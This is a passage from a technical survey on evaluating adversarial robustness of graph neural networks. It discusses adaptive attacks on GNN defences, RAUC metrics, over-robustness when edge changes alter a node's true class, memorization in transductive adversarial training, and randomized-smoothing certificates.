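On average, (R)AUC was 40% lower under the adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from a plain GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Mujkanovic and colleagues also published the RAUC of every model under global attacks designed for every other model. These are the figures for attacks designed for the tuned GCN and for attacks designed for the model itself:

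| Model | Poisoning: GCN's attack | Poisoning: own attack | Evasion: GCN's attack | Evasion: own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| R-GCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
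| Soft Median | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Under the GCN's attack, every defence looks better than the GCN. GNNGuard's RAUC is more than twice the GCN's for poisoning and nearly twice for evasion. Under their own evasion attacks, SVD, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN all do worse than the GCN, and Pro-GNN only equals it. Soft Median keeps a clear lead for evasion.

The average drop across the seven defences in this table is about 44% for poisoning and 43% for evasion. Without SVD, the averages are between 35% and 37%. SVD's accuracy fell to 24% with 2.5% of edges changed before training. With 5% changed after training, it fell to 9%, far below the 30.2% accuracy of always predicting Cora's most common class.

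RAUC can fall by a much larger percentage than accuracy. If a stronger attack brought model 1 down to the perceptron's level at a budget of 6% instead of 10%, its RAUC would fall by 40%, from 0.0100 to 0.0060, but its accuracy at a budget of 2.5% would fall only from 75% to 71.7%. The relative drop in RAUC is larger because RAUC subtracts the perceptron's accuracy first. That is reasonable, since the perceptron's accuracy doesn't depend on the graph, but readers could easily mistake the 40% for a drop in accuracy.

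Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN. These scores are upper bounds on robustness, and the GCN's is probably tighter than the defences' because researchers have spent years developing attacks on GCNs. Stronger attacks on the defences might lower their scores. But the GCN's bound can be loose too. In the table, its RAUC for poisoning is 0.12 under the attack designed for it but 0.10 under perturbations designed for Pro-GNN. If Mujkanovic and colleagues had used only each model's own attack, the GCN would have beaten five of the seven defences in that setting. With perturbations designed for other models included, it beats only SVD and ties with three others.

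Results also varied between graphs. GRAND was a good choice on CiteSeer but less so on Cora. Researchers developed most defences using these two graphs, so robustness on other graphs could be even worse.

### Does higher accuracy go with robustness?

In image recognition, models that resist attacks better tend to be less accurate on clean images. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such trade-off for changes to edges, as the defences with higher clean accuracy also tended to have higher RAUC under adaptive attacks. They add that more powerful defences might still show one.

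The finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because RAUC includes clean accuracy. If two models lose accuracy at the same rate, one starting from 85% and the other from 80%, and the perceptron is at 65%, the formula above gives the more accurate model a RAUC 78% higher. Models would therefore show a positive correlation even if their clean accuracy were unrelated to how fast they lose it. With only eight models, a single failure like SVD, which had low clean accuracy in other studies, can also change the correlation a lot.

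Data from Hou and colleagues allow a better test. They attacked 18 graph neural networks directly with PGD and published each model's accuracy on the clean graph and with 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of edges changed. The perceptron scored 65.0%. RAUC computed from these figures has a correlation of 0.00 with clean accuracy, or 0.08 if the budgets stop at 15%. Because RAUC favors models with high clean accuracy, a correlation near zero suggests that those models lost accuracy faster. The drop in accuracy at a 10% budget does correlate positively with clean accuracy, at 0.47, but part of that may be noise, because a clean score that is high by chance also makes the drop look larger.

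Of the 18 models, APPNP, which is undefended, had the highest clean accuracy (86.3%), and TWIRLS-T, a defence, had the lowest (82.8%). But APPNP's RAUC was 30% lower than TWIRLS-T's, because its accuracy fell to 69.7% at a budget of 10%, while TWIRLS-T's fell only to 73.2%. If both had lost accuracy at the same constant rate, APPNP's RAUC would have been 43% higher than TWIRLS-T's.

Another pair, the GCN and GNNGuard, is a real counterpart to the straight-line example. Their RAUCs before rescaling were almost the same, about 0.0125. But the GCN started from 85.0% accuracy and GNNGuard from 83.1%, and GNNGuard lost less accuracy at every budget. With 10% of edges changed, RDA was 18.1% for the GCN and 15.5% for GNNGuard.

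These results don't establish a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, because the 18 models' clean accuracies span only 3.5 points, many of the models are closely related, and one kind of attack is a less thorough test than an envelope of several. RUNG had about average clean accuracy, 84.6%, but by far the highest RAUC, and it was the only model still more accurate than the perceptron with 30% of edges changed. A simpler reading of the data is that clean accuracy predicts very little about robustness among models that are all fairly accurate.

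Adversarial training, which Mujkanovic and colleagues left out, can lower clean accuracy. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) tested it on Cora against two attacks. Under one of them, it raised a GCN's accuracy from 73% to 76%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 84% to 73%. The trained model did better with the attack than without it, probably because it had learned from a graph that the same attack had changed. Its RDA is therefore negative, even though a user would gain three points under this attack and lose eleven when there is no attack.

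### A unit test made of old perturbations

Writing a new attack for every defence takes work, so Mujkanovic and colleagues also released the perturbed graphs from their own attacks. Anyone with a new defence can run it on these graphs without designing an attack. *GPromptShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for a method of adapting pretrained graph models, still uses the collection and reports that it contains about 2,700 graphs, with budgets from 0% to 15%.

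The perturbed graphs work like a unit test in software, a quick check that a piece of code must pass. If accuracy on even one of them drops to the level of an undefended model, the defence's advantage isn't robust in the worst case. The test can be quite demanding because some perturbations transfer well to other models. The global poisoning attacks designed for Pro-GNN lowered RAUC to between 0.10 and 0.15 for every model.

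But a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. If SVD had been a new defence, the collection would have contained no graphs designed for it. On the other models' poisoning graphs, SVD had a RAUC between 0.14 and 0.29, above the GCN's lowest score of 0.10. Under evasion, its RAUC was at least 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the GCN. The unit test would therefore have ranked SVD as more robust than an undefended GCN, even though an attack designed for SVD reduced its RAUC to 0.02.

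The attack on SVD also barely affected the other models, leaving them with RAUCs between 0.48 and 0.55. One set of perturbations is therefore unlikely to expose the weakness of every defence. Developers can also tune their defences on a public collection, after which a good score may no longer indicate much about robustness to new attacks.

Later studies also found that transferred attacks are too weak. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that attacks computed on undefended models lost much of their effect against defended ones. When the attacker targeted Jaccard-GCN or R-GCN directly, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to zero, with only a slightly higher total budget. Hou and colleagues transferred attacks to RUNG from every model they tested, and all these attacks were weaker than the direct attack. Even an attack computed on a second copy of RUNG was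 slightly weaker, because that copy had learned different weights.

### When is an attack adaptive enough?

Research on images had already shown why adaptive attacks are necessary. Mujkanovic and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting attacks, and that a later study broke seven of nine other defences. They argue that anyone who proposes a defence should have to show that it works, which includes making a reasonable effort to break it.

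It is hard to define a reasonable effort. The inventors know the defence best, but they also benefit if their attack fails. Half an hour was enough to break Jaccard-GCN, but a researcher who gave up on SVD after one day might have concluded that it was robust. A defence's score under adaptive attack therefore depends partly on its attackers' skill and patience, so scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the graph, budget and metric are the same.

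An adaptive test also has to let the attacker change the graph at the right stage. *RGDM* (2026) presents a defence that adds synthetic structure to the graph before training. Its main test runs ordinary Metattack on the original graph, with a budget of 25% of the original edges. An appendix adds an adaptive test in which the attacker can make the same number of changes to the graph the defence produces. If the defence has added many edges, those changes are a smaller share of the graph. This test also doesn't show what would happen if the attacker changed the original graph in anticipation of the defence, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did with SVD.

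## When an attack changes the right answer

The metrics so far all compare a model's prediction after an attack with the target's original class, which makes sense only if the attack leaves the right answer unchanged. Suppose an attacker deletes both of paper P's links to neural-network papers and adds two links to theory papers. These four changes are within Nettack's budget. P's text fits both subjects equally well, so Theory is now the better guess. If a model switches to Theory, the attack still counts as a success.

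A person can look at an altered image and confirm that it still shows a cat. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can't easily inspect a large graph this way. Researchers therefore limit the number of changed edges and assume that a few changes preserve every node's class. But most nodes have so few edges that even a few changes can replace a node's whole neighbourhood.

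### Three conditions for an adversarial graph

Gosch and colleagues compare the model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$, which stands in for the true class. They call an attacked graph adversarial for $f$ at a given node if it meets three conditions:

1. On the clean graph, $f$ and $g$ give the node the same class, so the clean prediction is correct.
2. On the attacked graph, $g$ still gives the node that class, so the attack preserves the true class.
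3. On the attacked graph, $f$ gives the node a different class.

Like ASR, this definition leaves out nodes that $f$ misclassified before the attack, since clean accuracy already reflects those errors. It also requires that the true class stay the same, which ASR does not.

In an earlier example, an attack changed the model's prediction for 240 of 800 correctly classified nodes. Suppose it also changed the true class of 300 of the 800:

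| | True class unchanged | True class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction unchanged | 400 (robust) | 160 (over-robust) |
| Prediction changed | 100 (adversarial) | 140 (correctly updated) |

ASR is 30%, but only 100 of the 240 changed predictions are errors if the other 140 match the nodes' new classes. ASR also counts another 160 nodes as robust, although the model now misclassifies them. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness, where a prediction that was correct on the clean graph stays the same after the true class has changed.

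### A synthetic graph with known answers

Real datasets don't come with a reference classifier that can say what a node's class should be after its links change. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated graphs with a contextual stochastic block model, which works as follows:

1. Choose each node's class, 0 or 1, with equal probability.
2. Draw 21 features for the node from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the class. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is $K$.
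3. Link each pair of nodes with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

The researchers chose link probabilities to imitate Cora, so a node has on average about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other. For each value of $K$, they trained models on ten graphs of 1,000 nodes. They then tested the models on 1,000 new nodes per graph, each added on its own to the original graph.

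Because they knew how the graphs arose, they could calculate the probability of each class from a new node's features, its links and the labels of the other nodes. The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the more probable class, and no other classifier has a lower expected error. It serves as $g$. It isn't infallible, since its accuracy was 91.7% at $K=1$, so "true class" here means the most likely class given the evidence. If the two classes are equally large, the calculation reduces to

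$$\log\frac{P(\text{class 1})}{P(\text{class 0})}=F+1.44\,(n_1-n_0)$$

where $F$ is the evidence from the features and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of neighbours in each class. Each link multiplies the odds by about 4.2. Adding a link to the other class has the same effect as deleting one to the node's own class, and Gosch and colleagues prove that these are the most efficient ways to change the true class.

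Suppose the toy citation graph followed the same link probabilities. P's text is neutral, so $F$ is zero, and its two links favour Neural Networks by about 18 to 1. Adding the link to T lowers the odds to 4.2 to 1, still in favour of Neural Networks, so the toy model is wrong to switch to Theory. With two added links to theory papers the odds are even, and with three they favour Theory. If an attacker used all four changes this way, the odds would be 18 to 1 for Theory, which would then be the right answer.

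### How often common budgets change the true class

Gosch and colleagues linked each new node to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed, then checked whether the Bayes-optimal classifier changed its answer. The table shows the percentage of nodes for which it did:

| Edge changes per node | $K=0.1$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
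| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| Node's degree | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Node's degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |
| *Best accuracy from features alone* | *50.8* | *68.4* | *83.4* | *92.6* | *99.3* |

The 99.4% in the $K=1$ column is for the budget that Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack. It is so high because the attacker can always add enough links to outnumber the original neighbours. If a node starts with $s$ neighbours of its own class and $d$ of the other, adding $s+d+2$ links to the other class gives that class a majority of $2d+2$. The links then favour the other class by at least 18 to 1, and only unusually strong features can outweigh them.

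A real attack may not make these changes. When Nettack chose the changes and used its whole budget, it altered the true class of 90.1% of nodes at $K=1$. Nettack keeps making changes after it has flipped a prediction, so some of the 99% of targets that a GCN misclassified on Cora-ML may have had a new true class by the end. It is hard to say how many, because the words in a Cora-ML paper may identify its subject much better than the synthetic features identify a class at $K=1$.

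### Measuring over-robustness

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes each prediction survives, divide by the node's degree and average over the nodes. They then repeat the calculation but stop counting when the true class changes. Over-robustness is the difference between the two averages, divided by the first. If a prediction survives four changes but the true class survives only three, a quarter of the robustness measured at that node is over-robustness.

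These are the results at $K=0.5$ with a budget equal to the node's degree:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Similar-node attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% | – |
| GCN | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Label propagation | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% | – |

The last three columns show over-robustness under different attacks. The similar-node attack links the target to nodes of the other class whose features are closest to the target's, so it can change the target's true class while giving the model little evidence of the change. GR-BCD follows the gradients of the model under attack. Label propagation spreads the known labels along the links and ignores the features.

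The GCN's over-robustness seems closely related to its poor accuracy. The Bayes-optimal classifier scored 90.3% on the same task, almost 19 points more than the GCN. A GCN combines the features of neighbouring nodes but doesn't receive their known labels as input, and at $K=0.5$ the features carry little information about the class. Adding label propagation raised the GCN's accuracy and reduced its over-robustness. At $K=5$, where the features alone are nearly enough to identify the class, the GCN's over-robustness under the similar-node attack was only 0.4%.

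Stronger attacks find less over-robustness because they usually flip the prediction before the true class changes. Over-robustness also affects rankings. Under DICE, an attack that here adds random links to nodes of the other class, the usual measure always ranks label propagation as the least robust method, but after correcting for changes in the true class, it is the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5. With Nettack and GR-BCD, the correction mostly doesn't change the rankings. This is another reason to use adaptive attacks, even for researchers who can't tell when the true class has changed.

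Preserving the distribution of degrees, as Nettack tries to do, does little to keep an attack from changing the right answer. An attacker can replace links $i$–$j$ and $u$–$v$ with $i$–$v$ and $u$–$j$, which leaves every node's degree the same but can join nodes of different classes. In a second kind of synthetic graph, turning Nettack's degree test on or off made almost no difference to over-robustness.

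The evidence from real graphs is weaker. On Cora-ML, the median GCN prediction for a node with one link stayed the same after more than ten changes under a version of the similar-node attack. Label propagation was almost as accurate as the GCN (84.0% against 87.1%) in tests where all the training nodes had labels, but it generally changed its prediction after fewer than half as many additions. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the GCN's most stable predictions are over-robust. They may be right, but a paper whose text is clearly about genetic algorithms should probably keep that label no matter how many odd citations someone adds.

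### Why robustness needs standard error

A constant classifier, which gives every node the same class, gets a perfect score under the three conditions, as it does by ASR. Its adversarial error, the probability that an attacker can produce an adversarial graph for a new node, is zero because no attack can change its prediction.

Measuring over-robustness reveals the constant classifier's flaw. At $K=1$, with a budget of the node's degree plus two, an attacker could change the true class of nearly every node that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier's predictions would stay the same.

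A classifier can score low on both measures and still predict badly. Adversarial and over-robust examples both require a clean prediction that matches the Bayes-optimal answer, so neither can exist for a classifier that always gives the opposite answer. Gosch and colleagues use this classifier to prove that perfect robustness, even by their stricter definition, doesn't imply good predictions. At $K=1$ its accuracy would be about 8.3%. Robustness figures therefore need to be reported with standard error, the share of nodes misclassified without an attack.

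### The no-trade-off theorem

Gosch and colleagues combine the three kinds of error into one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(f)+\lambda\big(\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f,g)+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{over}(f,g)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the standard error, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{over}$ are the probabilities that an attacker can produce an adversarial or an over-robust example, and the weights can't be negative. The theorem concerns one new node joining a fully labelled graph. It assumes that:

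- the reference classifier $g$ is Bayes-optimal;
- the set of classifiers to choose from includes a Bayes-optimal one;
- exact ties between the classes have zero probability.

Under these assumptions, any classifier that minimizes the objective is Bayes-optimal, whatever the weights. A Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest possible standard error, and both of its robustness terms are zero because it agrees with $g$ before and after every attack. Any classifier that disagrees with it on more than a negligible set of graphs has a higher standard error, and can't offset this because its robustness terms can't be negative. Optimal accuracy and optimal robustness are therefore compatible for the new node.

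The result depends heavily on how the theorem defines robustness. If a robust model must never change a prediction within the budget, then at $K=1$ and a budget of degree plus two, an attacker who changed the links could make the model's answer outdated for almost every node it had classified correctly.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best classifier, or that a particular kind of graph neural network can represent it. The GCN's 71.5% at $K=0.5$ suggests this is a serious limitation. On real graphs the Bayes-optimal classifier is unknown, and a global attack changes many nodes' links together, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem therefore can't explain why the more accurate defences tended to have higher RAUC in the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues.

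### Limits on changes to each node

Global attacks can also change the right answer, because a budget for the whole graph lets the attacker concentrate changes on a few nodes. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found that most of the nodes that a global attack flipped had received more changes than they had links, even at moderate budgets. By their count, a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, which apparently counts each link in both directions. Even half that number is large when most nodes have fewer than three links.

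Gosch and colleagues developed a version of PR-BCD, called LR-BCD, that also limits the changes to each node, usually to half its degree. With a global budget of 25%, a GCN on Cora-ML kept 48.5% accuracy under LR-BCD and 38.0% under PR-BCD. Without the local limits the two attacks were about equally strong, so the limits account for most of the gap. In the synthetic graphs above, if all of a node's neighbours shared its class, most still would after this many changes. But the right limit depends on the application, and they have no general method for choosing it.

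The limits also matter for training. A model trained against the attack without local limits learned to rely mostly on each node's own features. Such a model is very hard to attack through the links, but it gains little from them.

Researchers can also use tasks in which the meaning of a change is clearer. For example, adding an account to the record of who shared a news story doesn't make a false story true. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) includes an attack of this kind and reports that graph transformers, a newer type of model, can be extremely vulnerable even when the attacker may make only meaningful changes. Attacks that alter the right answer therefore don't account for all the vulnerability researchers have measured.

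### Remembering the clean graph

A constant classifier gives itself away through low clean accuracy. Gosch and colleagues describe a defence that can't be caught this way. In the standard task, which researchers call transductive, the test nodes and their links are already in the graph during training. The defender can store a copy of that graph, $G$, and use it in place of whatever graph $\tilde{G}$ arrives later:

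$$\tilde{f}(\tilde{G})=f(G)$$

This works with any model. A GCN with 83.5% clean accuracy would still score 83.5% after an evasion attack of any size, so its ASR and RDA would be zero. An adaptive attack couldn't reduce its accuracy either, because the model never uses the attacked graph. But the defence has not learned to tell good links from bad ones, and it would ignore genuine new links too.

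No one would publish this as a defence, but a trained model can do something similar by accident. Adversarial training often goes together with self-training, which has two stages:

1. Train a first model on the labelled nodes and use it to predict the classes of all the others, including the test nodes, on the clean graph.
2. Train a new model on all the nodes, using those predictions as if they were labels.

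In self-training, a new model trains on a first model's predictions and can memorize what the first model predicted for each test node. Gosch and colleagues re-examined an adversarial training method from 2019 and found that most of its apparent benefit came from self-training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made a GCN less robust.

They then applied the same procedure to GPRGNN, a model that learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance. On Cora, it scored 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after a PGD attack with a budget of 100% of the edges. Gosch and colleagues explain that the model behaved like a perceptron that had memorized the predicted label for each set of features. The high score hints at this memorization, since the features-only model that Jin and colleagues tested on Cora reached only 62.12%.

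The remedy is to keep the validation and test nodes out of the graph during training and add them only for evaluation, which researchers call an inductive test. These are GPRGNN's results on Cora under PR-BCD with a 25% budget:

| Training | Test nodes present in training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 81.8% | 52.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-training | No | 82.7% | 60.8% | 26.5% |
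| Self-training and adversarial training | No | 79.9% | 66.3% | 17.0% |
| Self-training and adversarial training | Yes | 82.0% | 81.6% | 0.5% |

The last two rows aren't a perfect comparison, because the model in the last row was trained against a much stronger attack (100% of edges instead of 20%), but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Both methods also have real benefits in the inductive results, where self-training added 8.8 points of adversarial accuracy and adversarial training added another 5.5 but lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points.

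All eight earlier studies of adversarial training that Gosch and colleagues list used the transductive setting, including the one that introduced SAT. SAT lost accuracy under attack, so it didn't memorize everything, but its results could still somewhat overstate its robustness. The problem doesn't affect every model equally. In transductive tests on Cora-ML, *EvA* (2025) reports that a GCN's accuracy under PR-BCD fell from 79.48% with 1% of edges changed to 56.86% with 20%. The paper's main experiments are inductive, however, because of the risk of memorization.

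Poisoning tests avoid this flaw because the model never has a clean copy to memorize. For evasion, inductive tests are the better choice, but they can be harder to run. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes the transductive setting as flawed but uses it anyway, following earlier work. Its method predicts a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, and it uses a separate group of calibration nodes to determine how large the sets are. In an inductive test, the attacked nodes can also affect the model's outputs for the calibration nodes, which makes that probability much harder to guarantee.

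## Certified accuracy and expected robustness

A robustness score based on an attack can fall when someone finds a stronger attack. A certificate guarantees that a prediction won't change under any attack within the budget, but that prediction may be wrong. Expected robustness measures how a model responds to random changes, so it doesn't depend on an attack either, but it can miss rare changes that do a lot of damage.

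### Voting over random graphs

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, developed a certificate that works for any graph neural network. It relies on randomized smoothing, which turns an ordinary model (the base classifier) into a more stable one:

1. Make a random copy of the graph by deleting each existing link with probability $p_-$ and adding each missing link with probability $p_+$.
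2. Let the base classifier predict the target's class on this copy.
3. Repeat this many times and choose the class with the most votes.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which is the model that takes the vote. The base classifier may be much easier to attack.

Earlier methods used the same probability for deletions and additions, which doesn't work for sparse graphs. On Cora-ML, a probability of 1% would give each node about 28 random neighbours on top of its existing six or so. With separate probabilities, $p_+$ can be tiny. In one test, Bojchevski and colleagues set $p_-$ to 0.4 and $p_+$ to 0.00002, which on average deletes about 3,200 of Cora-ML's 7,981 links and adds about 79.

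### From votes to a certified radius

The certified radius for deletions, $r_d$, is the largest number of link deletions that provably cannot change a prediction, and $r_a$ is the corresponding radius for additions. The calculation is simplest when the noise only deletes links ($p_+=0$).

Suppose the attacker deletes $r$ links. A random copy of the clean graph also lacks all $r$ of them with probability $p_-^r$, and such a copy is indistinguishable from a copy of the attacked graph. If a share $p$ of the clean copies votes for the winning class, at most $1-p$ votes against it. In the worst case, all these opposing votes come from copies that lack the $r$ links. The opposing share on the attacked graph is then $(1-p)/p_-^r$, so the prediction can't change as long as

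$$\frac{1-p}{p_-^{\,r}}<\frac12$$

With a vote share of 95% and $p_-=0.4$, the opposing share could reach 31% after two deletions and 78% after three, so $r_d$ is 2. Raising $p_-$ to 0.8 at the same vote share increases $r_d$ to 10. But more noise makes the base classifier's task harder, and if it lowered the vote share to 80%, $r_d$ would be only 4.

If the attacker adds links, a noisy copy of the attacked graph is only sure to look like a noisy copy of the clean graph when the noise deletes every added link. The winning class therefore keeps at least a share $p\,p_-^r$ of the votes, and this share must be above one half. With a vote share of 95% and $p_-=0.8$, this allows only two additions. Noise that only deletes links is weak protection against added links, which most attackers prefer.

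However, a large $r_d$ is also useful when an attacker has already added links to the graph that the defender sees. Deleting those links would recover the original graph, so a certificate for that many deletions proves that the smoothed classifier would have made the same prediction on the original graph. The certificate doesn't cover any effect that the added links had on training.

When the noise both adds and deletes links, Bojchevski and colleagues sort the possible noisy graphs into $r_a+r_d+1$ groups. All graphs in a group have the same ratio between their probability under the clean input and their probability under the attacked input. They then assume that the winning class got its votes from the groups that become rarest after the attack. The calculation stays fast because the number of groups doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

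The true vote share is unknown, so the certificates use a lower confidence bound estimated from a million random copies. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence. Certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes.

The number of copies limits the certified radius. With deletion-only noise at $p_-=0.8$ and 99% confidence, a unanimous vote can certify at most 31 deletions with 10,000 copies and 51 with a million. Studies that use different numbers of copies can therefore report different radii for the same model.

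A small certified radius doesn't prove that a successful attack exists. The calculation assumes the worst base classifier consistent with the observed votes, and the real one may be much more robust.

### Certified ratio and certified accuracy

The certified ratio is the share of nodes whose prediction provably can't change within a given radius, whether or not it is correct. Certified accuracy is the share whose prediction is both certified and correct. Bojchevski and colleagues report the certified ratio for graphs, but certified accuracy only for a test on images, where it fell from 54% at a radius of 1 to 18% at a radius of 7.

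The two metrics can rank models differently. Here are the two models from the earlier example of a reversed ranking, with invented certificates for the same budget as the attack:

| Out of 1,000 nodes | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Certified | 520 | 600 |
| Certified and right | 500 | 420 |
| Right after the attack | 540 | 480 |
| Certified ratio | 52% | 60% |
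| Certified accuracy | 50% | 42% |

Model 2 has the higher certified ratio because 180 of its certified predictions are wrong. A classifier that always predicts Cora's most common class would have a certified ratio of 100% at every radius but a certified accuracy of 30.2%.

Readers can't calculate certified accuracy exactly from the certified ratio and clean accuracy alone. It is at most the smaller of the two and at least their sum minus 100%, so it lies between 42% and 52% for model 1 and between 20% and 60% for model 2.

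Certified accuracy is especially useful alongside an attack. If the attack in the table was against the smoothed models, model 1's worst-case accuracy is between 50% and 54%, and model 2's is between 42% and 48%. Model 1 is therefore better in the worst case, which the attack alone couldn't show.

Certified accuracy probably underestimates a model's accuracy under global attacks. Bojchevski and colleagues certify each node separately, so flipping the predictions for two uncertified nodes may require different changes to the graph. An attacker who must choose one set of changes for the whole graph may not be able to flip both.

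It is also easy to compare certified accuracy with the wrong attack metric. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns network traffic instead of graphs, compares it with 1 minus ASR. The paper notes that the two have different denominators, because certified accuracy counts all inputs, but still treats gaps of up to 30 points as a sign that its certificates are conservative. For model 2 above, 1 minus ASR is 80%, 38 points above its certified accuracy. The different denominators account for 32 of those points, and the other 6 are the gap between its adversarial accuracy and its certified accuracy.

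### What more noise does

Bojchevski and colleagues certified a GCN on Cora-ML against changes to the words in papers, using several noise levels. More noise increased the largest radii they could certify but reduced the share of nodes certified at small radii. Clean accuracy differed by at most 2% between noise levels, so it can't explain much of the difference in certified ratio.

Noise in the words sometimes made the smoothed classifier more accurate than the base classifier, perhaps because it works like dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But clean accuracy fell as the flip probabilities for links increased. Comparing certified ratios across noise levels is therefore riskier for links, because the classifier may also make more mistakes at a setting with a higher ratio.

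They also report the largest certified radius averaged over all nodes, again for a GCN and changes to words:

| $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Average $r_d$ | Average $r_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

In the last two rows, turning off random additions raised the average radius for deletions by almost half but cut the average radius for additions by more than half, so the choice of noise depends on the expected attack. Like the certified ratio, these averages include wrong predictions.

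The ranking of models also depended on the type of change, with GAT having the highest certified ratios for changes to words and APPNP for changes to links. Added links were the hardest to certify against, probably because most nodes have few neighbours. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three models was really robust, especially to changes in links.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

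Some newer certificates replace random noise with a fixed division of the graph. *AGNNCert* (2025) assigns each link to one of several subgraphs, runs the same model on each subgraph and counts each result as a vote. A changed link affects only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class has 45 votes and the runner-up has 10, up to 17 changed links can't alter the prediction. This guarantee is certain, whereas the one from smoothing holds with 99% confidence. The main measure in *AGNNCert*, the certified perturbation size, again requires only that predictions stay the same, not that they are correct.

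With the division above, one injected node with 20 links could change 20 votes, more than the 17 the prediction can tolerate. *AGNNCert* also offers a second division, which treats each link as two one-way links and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same subgraph. An injected node then affects at most one vote, however many links it has, so the same margin would cover 17 injected nodes.

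For poisoning, the method has to train a separate classifier on each part of the data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does this and likewise guarantees that a prediction stays the same. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, instead report certified accuracy. They compare their results with a perceptron, whose certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy however many links are changed. They treat any lower certified accuracy as trivial, and so call the earlier paper's certificates for link changes vacuous.

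The perceptron is hard to beat because dividing a sparse graph leaves few links in each part. With more than 50 parts, the subgraphs of Cora-ML have almost no links, and the networks trained on them do no better than a perceptron. But a large certified radius requires many parts, because the number of changes a vote can tolerate is at most half the number of voters.

To avoid this problem, Gosch and colleagues train a first network on each part, add links between nodes that it confidently places in the same class, and then train a second network on the denser graph. This raised clean accuracy to around 76% in tests of changes to links, and certified accuracy stayed above the perceptron's accuracy over a range of budgets. The method is less suitable for graphs with low homophily.

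*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) still uses smoothing. It reports accuracy and RDA for its attacks, then computes smoothing certificates on graphs that Metattack has already poisoned, using 10,000 copies and 95% confidence. These certificates presumably cover further changes to the poisoned graph, but not the damage the poisoning has already done.

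### Averaging over a neighbourhood

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, consider typical changes within a budget instead of the worst one. They define a model's expected vulnerability as

$$\mathrm{Adv}_\epsilon[f]=\Pr\big[d\big(f(\tilde G,\tilde X),f(G,X)\big)>\sigma\big]$$

Here $G$ is the graph and $X$ its features, and $\tilde G$ and $\tilde X$ are randomly perturbed versions within distance $\epsilon$. The function $d$ measures how much the model's output changes, and $\sigma$ is the largest change the researcher tolerates. A model is robust in this sense if the probability that its output changes by more than $\sigma$ is no higher than a chosen limit $\gamma$.

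The true classes don't appear in the definition, so it has the same weaknesses as the prediction-change rate.

Abbahaddou and colleagues estimate the probability for changes to features as follows:

1. Draw a distance $r$ between 0 and $\epsilon$.
2. Change the features at random so that the most altered node moves by exactly $r$.
3. Run the model and check whether its output moves by more than $\sigma$.
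4. Repeat this 100 times for each graph and take the share of samples in which it did.

They draw $r$ with density $Kr^{K-1}/\epsilon^K$, where $K$ is the number of features per node, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. With Cora's 1,433 features, fewer than one sample in a million has an $r$ below 99% of $\epsilon$. In practice, the metric therefore measures the effect of random changes that use almost the whole budget.

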